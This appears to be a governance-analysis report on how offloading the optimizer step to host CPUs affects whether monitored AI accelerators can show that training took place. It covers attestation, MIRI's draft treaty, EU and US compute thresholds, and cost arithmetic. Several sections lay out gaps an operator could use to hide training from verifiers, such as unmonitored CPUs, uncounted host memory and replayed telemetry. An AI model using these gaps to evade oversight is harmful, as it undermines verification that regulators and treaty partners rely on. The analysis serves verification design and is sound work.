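# Running the optimizer step outside attested AI accelerators: what it costs and what it hides

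## The parts of a training step and what an attested chip can report

In optimizer offloading, the last part of each step in training a neural network, the update of the model's weights, runs on a server's general-purpose processor (the host CPU) instead of on an AI accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the heavy arithmetic. Engineers devised it to save accelerator memory, and free software such as Microsoft's ZeRO-Offload does it on ordinary servers. It matters for AI governance because researchers who want to check from outside how data centers use their chips have mostly put their instruments on the accelerators, and because the weight update is what most plainly separates training a model from running a finished one. The question is whether a monitored accelerator can still show that training took place if the update happens on an unmonitored CPU.

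### The three phases of a step

A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts over many steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerator runs a batch of data, such as passages of text, through the network's layers to get its outputs. A formula called the loss then turns those outputs into one number that measures how wrong they were. In the backward pass, the accelerator works from the loss back through the layers and computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and produces the gradient, which has one number per parameter. In the optimizer step, or weight update, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the parameters slightly before the next batch.

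Inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or write code, runs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current that a single NVIDIA H200 GPU drew under many workloads and found that the update was what made training stand out most. They explain that memory bandwidth limits the update. It does little arithmetic on many numbers, so the chip spends the time fetching and storing them, and its power draw dips.

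The backward pass is also evidence of training, but weaker evidence than the update, since researchers also compute gradients to study a model without changing it. The frequency and length of updates depend on the kind of training. With gradient accumulation, the accelerator adds up the gradients from several forward and backward passes before each update, so updates come less often. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning, the optimizer changes only a small set of added parameters, so each update is short.

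The simplest optimizer would change each parameter by a fixed fraction of its gradient and store nothing between steps. Adam, the standard choice, stores two running averages for every parameter. One averages recent gradients to smooth out variation between batches. The other averages their squares, which measures how large the parameter's gradients usually are. Adam uses this second average to scale steps down for parameters with large gradients and up for those with tiny ones. Most large training runs also store a full-precision copy of the weights. The forward and backward passes use lower precision to save time and memory, but a single update is often so small that it would be lost to rounding at that precision. The optimizer therefore applies updates to the full-precision copy and passes back a rounded version.

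The two averages and the precise copy make up the optimizer state, which takes much more memory than the weights that the accelerator computes with. Offloading is possible because the forward and backward passes never read this state. It can stay in the host CPU's memory for the whole run, while the accelerator sends gradients to the CPU over the link between the two chips and receives new weights back. The accelerator still does nearly all of the arithmetic, but it no longer runs the optimizer step, which is the phase that Gargiulo and Kulp found easiest to recognise.

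### Why anyone wants to tell training from inference

Governments took an interest in training because new capabilities come from it and because it has needed large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the decade to 2024 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Chips are also easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe training as an especially practical stage to monitor because it needs so much computing power.

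Heim and colleagues point out that a customer could use the same cluster for the same length of time for one large training run, for several small ones or to serve a model to the public. Multiplying chips by hours gives an upper limit on how much training could have happened, which may be enough for a rule about total computing power. It isn't enough for an agreement that restricts new training but lets existing models keep working. That requires a way to tell training from other uses, which the literature calls workload classification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both the classification of workloads and the verification of claims about them among the field's unsolved problems.

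Existing rules use neither. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above its own threshold. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on figures supplied by developers, and that no government in the survey had an independent technical way to check them. Self-reporting may be tolerable between a regulator and a company with a reputation to lose. It is much weaker between rival states, because a state that suspects its rival of training in secret has a reason to do the same. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a main argument for verification.

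### What a chip can sign for

Attestation is the best-developed tool for trusting a distant machine. An attested chip produces a signed report about itself, which a remote party can check without trusting the chip's owner. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the silicon of its accelerators at the factory. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an NVIDIA technical post of July 2026, states that software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the chip loads only NVIDIA-signed firmware at startup, and that the hardware blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset. On request, the chip signs a report of its identity, firmware and configuration, and a checking service compares the report with known-good values.

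Attestation can therefore reliably report an accelerator's identity and firmware, but establishing what code it runs is harder. Customers' programs start only after attestation has succeeded, so the accelerator's report doesn't describe what they do. The evidence about software comes from the host CPU. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a confidential virtual machine, a sealed compartment whose contents even the server's owner can't read, and can sign measurements of it. NVIDIA's service checks these measurements together with the GPU's report. An optimizer offloaded to the CPU could therefore be attested if it ran inside such a compartment, but a verifier who looked only at the accelerator's report would learn nothing about it. Even with both reports, the verifier would need to know that the measured software was incapable of training and could not load other software later.

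A verifier would ideally get signed readings of activity over time, such as operations performed or bytes moved. In a design described by O'Gara and colleagues, meters in a protected area of the chip count clock cycles or similar quantities, and the chip signs the counts with its private key. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links, including PCIe, the standard link to the host CPU. But these are debugging counters exposed through firmware interfaces, so they offer little resistance to a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance-grade metering, and four more years to deploy it widely enough to matter.

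NVIDIA built attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's model and data from the company that hosts them. Activity counters can leak what a program is doing, so the chip disables them in its full confidential mode, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. That mode currently provides the strongest attestation, but it leaves a verifier of training without the readings they would most like to have. Attestation also typically happens only once, at startup, according to the July 2026 post, so a valid report is not evidence of what the chip runs later.

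### How far attestation reached in late 2026

Frontier training uses tens of thousands of accelerators together, sometimes more than a hundred thousand, but confidential computing at first supported only one. NVIDIA later added a mode for the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) that places eight GPUs and their four switches in one protected virtual machine but leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes for the newer Blackwell B200 still listed one GPU per virtual machine as the generally available arrangement. By July 2026, the company was describing support for up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links.

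The largest attested unit so far is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA presents as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This changes the question of offloading because the host CPUs are now inside the attested unit. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* named Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers in connection with Vera Rubin's confidential computing. Still, a run on 100,000 GPUs would span about 1,400 such racks, and a verifier would have to know that the list of racks was complete.

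Even a single rack is hard to verify as a whole. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a June 2026 conference talk on the open problems, including how to bind dozens of separate components into one trusted system. Without such binding, a fake device could relay a verifier's challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and present the answer as its own, or someone could substitute one component for another. Support also varies by manufacturer. The blogger elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, some time after November 2025, that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that Anthropic trains on chips from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA.

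Confidential mode can also slow offloading, because the system encrypts everything that passes between CPU and GPU and, in many configurations, stages it in an intermediate area of memory called a bounce buffer. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 percent in its July 2026 tests, but those tests covered inference, which sends little data across that link. In its post about the tests, NVIDIA warns that the performance of workloads with heavy transfers depends on how much encrypted bandwidth is available. Offloaded training is one such workload, because it moves gradients and weights between CPU and GPU at every update.

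### Tenants and operators

How much any of this helps depends on whom the verifier is checking. A cloud tenant rents machines and controls only the software on them. The provider can act as the verifier or supply it with information, and Heim and colleagues describe what data the provider has. Billing records show which hardware the tenant had and for how long, and a tenant can hardly falsify them. Providers also collect power consumption and network traffic for the cluster, and some record how busy each accelerator and its memory are. A tenant could change those readings by reshaping the workload, which would probably slow it down, but could not forge them. Providers do not normally inspect code or data. A tenant can easily offload the optimizer, since this only requires changing a software setting. However, the provider also owns the host CPU and could measure its activity, unless confidential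 computing prevents this.

The harder case is an operator that runs the data center itself. This case matters most for treaties, and for the several leading AI companies that run their own data centers or are closely tied to the firms that do. Telemetry, the chip's readings of its own power, temperature and memory use, normally reaches the outside world through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp stress that such an operator could make up readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while running something else, and that no improvement in the classifier would help. Signed readings would prevent this in principle. But NVIDIA's confidential mode defends only against basic physical attacks, such as a device listening on the PCIe link, and Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated ones out of scope. A state-backed operator has physical access to the chips and as much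 time as it wants to attempt sophisticated attacks.

Some researchers use instruments that belong to the verifier, which removes the need to trust the chip's own reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes an operator who controls all the software on the GPU but cannot touch a current probe clamped to its power supply. This method requires access to the building and someone to guard the probe. The probe also measures only the GPU's supply, so it does not record what the host CPU is doing.

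### Three claims about the update

Discussions of offloading tend to conflate a legal claim, a physical claim and a claim about method, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

Whether changing a model's weights legally counts as training depends on the wording of the statute or treaty. If the text defines training by the change to the weights, an operator who moves the update to a CPU is still bound by it. Offloading could at most make a violation harder to detect.

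Only measurements on each combination of hardware and software can settle the physical claim that the update leaves a recognisable trace on the accelerator. Gargiulo and Kulp explain the trace by saying that GPU memory bandwidth limits the update, which does not apply when the update runs on the host CPU. The accelerator would still have to send out its gradients and receive new weights, and might sit idle in between, so offloading could replace one trace with another.

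A verifier may be able to detect training without a trace of the optimizer update. The backward pass stays on the accelerator when the update is offloaded, does not occur in inference, and accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes together. The verifier may not need to recognise any phase of training either. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the operator's declared work, which was inference and idling, and had it flag whatever departed from them. By design, such a detector does not depend on the update. It is unclear whether it would catch training with the update moved elsewhere, because none of the five disguises in Kimpson's experiment involved the host CPU, and its measurements of the current were adapted from ones that Gargiulo and Kulp had picked to separate ordinary training from inference.

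## How treaty drafts and laws define training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban would start at 10²³.

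### Training as a change to parameters

In Article II, Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by some other method of search or learning. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A process is therefore training if it changes the model's parameters in order to improve the model. Computing gradients to study a model and then discarding them would not be a training run. The same article's definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques such as prompting, which do not alter a trained model.

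The definition does not depend on the hardware. The limits in Article IV apply to the total number of operations in a run, whether on a GPU or a CPU. When accelerators compute the gradients and a CPU applies them, both are part of the same computational process, so an operator could not defend itself by pointing out that its accelerators had never changed a weight. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries another version of the treaty. Its *Article II* has the same definition of a training run, and its *Article IV* has the same three limits, again without mentioning any type of processor.

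### The hardware that the treaty would monitor

The duties to declare and monitor hardware are narrower. They apply to AI chips, which Scher and colleagues define as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", such as GPUs and TPUs. A group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s is a covered chip cluster. The drafters chose this threshold because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

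Each state would have to house its covered clusters in declared facilities, submit a register of the AI chips in them (type, number, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers), and accept continuous on-site verification of chip use. These requirements do not clearly cover ordinary server CPUs. The treaty's production rules would not track them either, since they follow AI chips from the factory to a declared facility but control other advanced chips only when they are sold to buyers outside the coalition.

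The boundary is not firm, however, because the definition of AI chips may extend to hardware that was designed for other uses "but can be effectively repurposed", and the drafters leave the exact wording to an annex that has not been written. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they say they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. That works for deciding which clusters are large enough to matter, but it does little to bring host CPUs under monitoring, because a CPU adds very little to the capacity of the accelerators it serves.

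Under Article V, states should also avoid housing AI chips alongside "non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware", because mixing the two might make it harder to verify what the AI chips do. A host CPU is presumably ancillary, since the accelerators depend on it to load data and start programs, but this is less clear when it also runs the optimizer. The draft does not define "ancillary", and its notes describe the rule as useful but not strictly necessary. The boundary is even less clear for integrated hardware such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack containing both CPUs and GPUs, which the drafters give as an example of a covered cluster.

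The gap matters only for undeclared training. An operator who declared a run above 10²² operations would have to hand over all of its training code, which would show any offloading. Inspectors would also check the code against a list of approved techniques, and the draft names optimizers among the methods the list could cover. An operator who declared a facility as serving existing models would submit no training code, so the verifier would depend on monitoring of the AI chips and other checks, such as rerunning declared work.

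### The memory criterion

In April 2026 MIRI announced a wider definition of a covered cluster. As worded in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty would also cover any cluster with more "accelerator memory" than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. MIRI made the change in response to distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together over the internet. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) explains that a limit on computing capacity was not enough because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a very large model. Rahman estimates that the memory criterion would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

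Host memory does not count towards the 1,280 GB. MIRI equates accelerator memory with high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind packaged with an AI chip, and ordinary server CPUs use a different kind. This weakens the criterion, because offloading moves the optimizer state into host memory. Rahman's figure of 91 billion parameters allows about 14 bytes of accelerator memory per parameter, enough for low-precision weights, gradients and Adam's optimizer state, so Rahman seems to assume that the state stays on the accelerators. With the state offloaded, the same accelerator memory could hold a larger model. The drafters could correct for this by counting the host memory in servers that contain AI chips, but more small clusters would then have to register.

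It is also unclear whether the change is settled. MIRI's April post presents it as already made, but in May Rahman was still recommending it to the treaty's drafters. MIRI's May *Summary* of the agreement, the website's version of the treaty, and the 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues all give the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents and do not mention memory. The April revision concerned only which clusters to register, not the definition of a training run.

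### How the European Union counts training compute

The EU's AI Act, unlike MIRI's draft, is in force. It does not ban training, so separating training from other activities matters less. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's provider must assess and reduce the risks it poses.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out how to count training compute. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10²⁵ test, it uses a broader measure that covers all compute contributing to the model's capabilities and always includes the compute behind parameter updates.

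The broader measure includes some inference. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples, keeps the best ten and does not make the data public, the forward passes for all 100 count as training compute, although no parameter changed while the model was writing them. But providers can leave out evaluations and other purely diagnostic work. They can also leave out recomputation of activations, in which the accelerator discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again during the backward pass. A verifier who added up all accelerator operations during training would therefore include some work that the Commission lets providers leave out, and would miss some that it counts.

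The Commission also covers parameter changes that involve no training step. When a developer merges several models by averaging their weights, the compute used to train those models counts towards the new model's total. It is uncertain whether averaging would count as a training run under MIRI's draft, since averaging changes parameters without any search or learning.

On its plain meaning, the phrase "directly contributing to parameter updates" includes the optimizer step, which is the update itself, and the annex does not limit it to any type of processor. But the Commission's methods for estimating the total barely count this step. One method has no term for the optimizer. It multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in a full pass, which the Commission defines as a forward and a backward pass. For large language models of the usual design, this comes to about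 six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The other method uses the hardware: the provider multiplies the number of "GPUs or other hardware units" by the duration of the run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s. At a peak of 300 TFLOPS and half of that speed in practice, the total is about 10²³ operations. The phrase "other hardware units" is broad enough to include host CPUs, but the worked examples count only GPUs. Offloading would hardly change the result even if the GPUs sat idle while the CPU computed each update, because the run would last longer but average utilisation would fall in proportion.

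Leaving out the optimizer barely changes the compute total. An update takes only a handful of operations per parameter, while the rest of training takes six per parameter for every token in a batch, which may contain millions of tokens. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, a margin far larger than the optimizer's share.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, are more explicit about the update. They count "optimisation steps that directly modify the model's weights" as training compute. But they advise that providers can omit element-wise operations, which treat each number separately, because matrix multiplications make up nearly all of the total. Adam's update consists of element-wise operations, so providers following this advice can leave it out of the count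 even though it is training. The study's hardware formula also refers only to accelerators, while the Commission's allows for other units. The choice between the hardware and parameter methods matters much more than these details. In a comparison of 23 estimates presented in the study, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4.

These rules may change. The Digital Omnibus, a law that applies from 27 July 2026, amends the EU's AI Act. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an attempt to simplify the Act's implementation and reduce its overlap with other rules. Anyone applying the 2025 counting method would need to check it against the amended Act and any newer guidance. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged a change to the 10²⁵ threshold, which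 dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to one. A different threshold would change which models have extra duties, but would not in itself make the choice of processor matter.

### Thresholds in the United States

The American rules also base their thresholds on the total number of operations used in training. As Rahman summarises them, the now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

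A developer could use the exact wording of these laws to argue that CPU operations don't count toward the total. Even if a court agreed, the forward and backward passes on the accelerators would still count, so the developer could subtract only the optimizer's small share. This could help only a developer whose total was already almost exactly at the threshold.

The executive order separately required reporting of large computing clusters. According to Rahman, this applied to those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast connections between machines. Rahman adds that every cluster threshold enacted or proposed before the memory criterion relied on computing capacity alone. An operator cannot lower a cluster's capacity by moving one part of a program to another chip, because capacity depends on the installed machines.

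### What offloading changes

Under all of these texts, an operator who moves the optimizer step to a host CPU has essentially the same legal duties as before. Offloading also has little effect on the evidence available under the compute-threshold laws, because that evidence comes mainly from developers. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and impose fines, and it expects providers to document how they estimated their training compute. A provider who wanted to conceal a large run would have to conceal the GPU-hours it used, which remain in the provider's accounts regardless of where the update happens.

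MIRI's treaty is more exposed because it is meant for states that do not trust each other's records. For example, accelerators in two facilities could run the same forward and backward passes on the same model. In one facility, researchers examine the gradients and delete them. In the other, host CPUs use the gradients to update the weights, then send the new weights back to the accelerators. Only the second facility is conducting a training run under Article II, but the update happens on processors that the treaty does not clearly require anyone to monitor. A verifier would have to infer the update from traffic to and from the accelerators, or from evidence outside them.

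Article VII of the draft could close much of this gap. It requires operators to switch off "AI hardware" when the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about its use. This term is broader than "AI chips" and means all computer hardware for training and running AIs, so it would include a CPU that applies gradients. If the technical body had doubts, the operator would have to satisfy it that the CPUs were not training a model or else shut the machines down. But if the body took the absence of an optimizer step on the accelerators as proof of inference, it would have no reason to use this power.

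## The arithmetic of moving the optimizer step

An inspector could safely treat a missing optimizer step as proof that a workload is inference only if running the step on a CPU were too slow to be worthwhile. Counting operations and bytes is mostly enough to tell whether it is. The example used here is a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a single accelerator that sustains 400 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and processes 100,000 tokens per step. The times below are original estimates from round numbers, not published experimental results.

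### Operations per parameter

Most training still uses the update rule that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. At step t, the optimizer takes the gradient gₜ and computes, separately for every parameter θ:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

m and v are the running averages of the gradients and of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999 for them. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training, and the third line corrects for this. The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

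Because all of these operations are element-wise, a CPU can work through the parameters in any order and divide them among its cores.

*MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations in AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For each parameter, AdamW takes three operations to update the first average, four to update the second, two to compute the denominator and four to change the weight, for a total of 13. Plain Adam takes 12. These counts don't depend on how many tokens the step covers.

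The forward and backward passes, by contrast, do work for every token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the same six operations per parameter per token that the European Commission's formula uses. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass accounts for the other four because it computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights.

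This formula omits part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open language model for code, gives the missing term as 6 × sequence length × layer width × number of layers for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, including this term would add about 8 percent to the formula's total and make the optimizer's share of the work even smaller.

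In the 8-billion-parameter example, the forward and backward passes take 6 × 8 billion × 100,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is 12 seconds at 400 TFLOPS. The update takes about 10¹¹ operations, roughly 1/50,000 as many.

### Bytes per parameter

The update's share of memory is much larger. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the memory needed for training that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the three 32-bit numbers in the optimizer state. GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 3 GB of 16-bit weights but needs at least 24 GB for training.

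*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte budget, though the details vary between systems. *BAdam* (2024) gets 18 bytes because it counts the gradient at full precision. Some optimizers compress the two averages to about one byte each, as *Gefen* (2026) describes, which would halve the optimizer state to about 6 bytes per parameter.

The example model needs 16 GB for weights, 16 GB for gradients and 96 GB for optimizer state. The total, 128 GB, is too much for an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The accelerator must also hold activations, the forward pass's intermediate results. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 GB for GPT-2 processing a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each. Recomputing most of them reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Offloading the optimizer frees memory for the activations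 but doesn't shrink them.

### Why ZeRO-Offload moves the update and nothing else

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari et al., 2021) works out which parts of a training step to move from the GPU to the CPU. It represents the step as a graph whose nodes are either computations (the forward pass, backward pass and update) or stored data (the weights, gradients and averages). Each edge is a flow of data, weighted by the bytes it carries per step, which is 2 per parameter for 16-bit numbers and 4 for 32-bit ones. Assigning each node to the CPU or the GPU cuts the graph in two, and the edges that cross the cut are the traffic between the processors.

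The computation in the forward and backward passes grows with model size times batch size, while the computation in the optimizer step grows with model size alone. Because CPUs are far slower than GPUs at arithmetic, both passes have to stay on the GPU. A CPU with a peak of 3 TFLOPS would need at least 27 minutes for the passes that take the accelerator in the example 12 seconds.

The next constraint is traffic between the CPU and GPU. With the two passes merged into one node, the remaining graph consists of loops. In the main loop, the passes use the weights to produce gradients, and the update uses the gradients to produce new weights. Splitting a loop between the CPU and GPU cuts at least two edges, and each edge carries at least 2 bytes per parameter, so any split moves at least 4 bytes per parameter in every step.

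Most splits move more than that minimum. If the full-precision weights or either average were on a different processor from the update, the cut would cross at least one 4-byte edge and one 2-byte edge, moving at least 6 bytes. Putting the low-precision weights on a different processor from the forward and backward passes would also move 6 bytes, because both passes read them. Reaching the minimum therefore requires keeping the optimizer state with the update and the low-precision weights on the GPU.

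That leaves only the location of the gradients and of the update with its state. Ren and colleagues compared the remaining choices by the GPU memory they require:

| Gradients stored on | Update runs on | GPU memory per parameter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | GPU | 16 bytes | none |
| CPU | GPU | 14 bytes | 1.14-fold |
| GPU | CPU | 4 bytes | fourfold |
| CPU | CPU | 2 bytes | eightfold |

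(The paper prints 4 bytes in the last row, but an eightfold saving from 16 bytes leaves 2.) Moving both to the CPU saves the most memory, and any other split that saved as much would need more traffic or more CPU work. In the example, the GPU then holds only 16 GB of the 128 GB, plus a small buffer for outgoing gradients. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes the same split five years later.

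The 4-byte minimum applies when the whole optimizer state moves and the link carries 16-bit numbers. Some systems exceed it on purpose. *Deep Optimizer States* (Maurya, Ye and colleagues, 2024) converts gradients to 32 bits on the GPU before sending them, because the conversion is much faster there. With LoRA, traffic can fall below 4 bytes per parameter of the whole model, because only the small set of added parameters has gradients to send and new values to receive.

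A training system can offload the optimizer state and still run the update on the GPU. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for further training existing models, describes a mode that keeps the state off the GPU during the forward and backward passes, then fetches it back one portion at a time for the update. A test that looks for the optimizer step on the GPU could therefore still work. This mode also moves far more data, since the example's 96 GB of state would have to travel each way at every step, compared with 16 GB each way when the CPU runs the update.

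### How long the update takes on a CPU

A CPU that runs Adam spends most of its time waiting for memory. For each parameter, it reads the full-precision weight, the two averages and the gradient, a total of 16 bytes if the gradient is also in full precision. It then writes back the weight and the averages, another 12 bytes. At 28 bytes per parameter, the example's update moves 224 GB to or from memory.

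*SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CPU in NVIDIA's GH200, a superchip that joins a CPU and a GPU in one package, can move about 500 GB per second to and from its memory. At that rate the update takes about 0.45 seconds, while the arithmetic alone would take about 0.03 seconds at the CPU's peak speed. The 0.45-second estimate is somewhat optimistic, since *SuperOffload* reports a measured time of 0.61 seconds for a model of this size.

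The update is the part worth moving because the GH200's GPU has about 330 times the CPU's peak arithmetic speed but only eight times its memory bandwidth. With 4,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth, the GPU could run the update in about 0.06 seconds if the state fitted in its memory, so moving the update to the CPU adds only about 0.4 seconds of processing to a 12-second step.

The CPU also has to receive 16 GB of gradients and return 16 GB of weights. Over a PCIe link that carries 32 GB per second in each direction, each transfer takes 0.5 seconds. The link inside a GH200 carries 450 GB per second each way, so each transfer takes about 0.04 seconds. If every stage waits for the one before it, the time for a whole step is:

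T = forward pass + backward pass + gradients out + CPU update + weights back

For the example, this gives 12 + 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 13.45 seconds over PCIe, or 12 percent more than the passes alone. On the superchip it gives about 12.5 seconds, or 4 percent more.

Both figures assume efficient software and a fast CPU. Lian and colleagues list memory bandwidths of 100 and 150 GB per second for two older server designs, at which the update would take 2.2 and 1.5 seconds. Transfers can also be much slower than the link allows. Maurya and colleagues found that existing software sent gradients at only 2.5 GB per second, because it allocated temporary memory and converted the numbers on the CPU. At that speed, the example's gradients would take more than six seconds to leave the GPU.

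### How the overhead depends on tokens per step

The CPU update and the transfers take the same time however many tokens a step contains. The passes take less time when there are fewer tokens, so offloading then adds proportionally more time. The table shows this extra time for the example, calculated with the serial formula, as a share of the time for the passes.

| Tokens per step | Time for both passes | Extra time over PCIe | Extra time on a superchip |
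|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 120 s | 1% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 12 s | 12% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 2.4 s | 60% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 0.48 s | 300% | 108% |

At 400 TFLOPS and 500 GB per second, the CPU update alone takes as long as the forward and backward passes at about 3,700 tokens. This break-even point comes from solving 6 × N × tokens / F = 28 × N / B, where N is the number of parameters, F is the accelerator's operations per second and B is the CPU's memory bandwidth. N cancels, so the break-even point does not depend on the size of the model. A single transfer over the PCIe link breaks even at almost the same number of tokens. If the update and both PCIe transfers run in sequence, the break-even point is about 12,000 tokens.

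Large training runs are far above this range. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the ideal batch for the largest models they could train was one to two million tokens by the end of training. Gradient accumulation lets an accelerator process a batch in smaller pieces, but it can add traffic. Maurya and colleagues observed software that kept the running total of gradients in host memory, fetched it back to the GPU to add each new set of gradients, and then returned it to the host.

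The overhead would be largest for small fine-tuning jobs with a few thousand tokens per step. An operator could reduce it by using larger batches, but the model would then get fewer updates from the same amount of data, which may slow learning.

The example also assumes that one accelerator has a fast CPU to itself. In many servers, eight accelerators share one host. Together they would finish the passes eight times faster, but a 500 GB per second host would still need 0.45 seconds for the update, so the break-even would rise to about 30,000 tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns of a similar problem with offloading activations, which are much larger. Eight GPUs offloading at once would send about 3 TB per second to host memory, more than a two-processor server could handle with any generation of link.

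Adding more servers doesn't raise the break-even further if they divide the update among themselves. Ren and colleagues combine offloading with a method that assigns each GPU a different portion of the parameters. Each server's CPU then updates only its own portion, so CPU capacity grows with GPU capacity. At a million tokens per step, the update would add about 3 percent on the shared hosts described above.

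The break-even is also higher for mixture-of-experts models, because each token uses only some of the parameters while the optimizer must maintain all of them. If a model has ten times as many parameters in total as it uses for one token, the passes take a tenth as much work relative to the update, and the break-even in the single-accelerator example would rise from about 4,000 tokens to about 40,000.

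The choice of optimizer can make offloading impractical. Ma and colleagues point out that developers have used Muon, a newer optimizer, for large models such as Kimi K2. For most of the weights, Muon updates each matrix as a whole rather than element by element, using a series of matrix multiplications, the kind of work CPUs are worst at. With five rounds of these on matrices about 4,000 wide, the update takes roughly 100,000 operations per parameter instead of 13. For the example model, that would occupy a 3-TFLOPS CPU for more than four minutes per step. Developers who want to limit the CPU's work therefore have a reason to stay with Adam or another element-wise rule.

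### What overlapping removes

The serial formula overstates the added time because some of the stages can overlap. The backward pass produces gradients layer by layer, and ZeRO-Offload sends each group to the CPU while the GPU is still computing the next. It also returns finished weights while the CPU is updating the rest. Together, these overlaps reduce the added time over PCIe in the example from 1.45 seconds to about 0.5.

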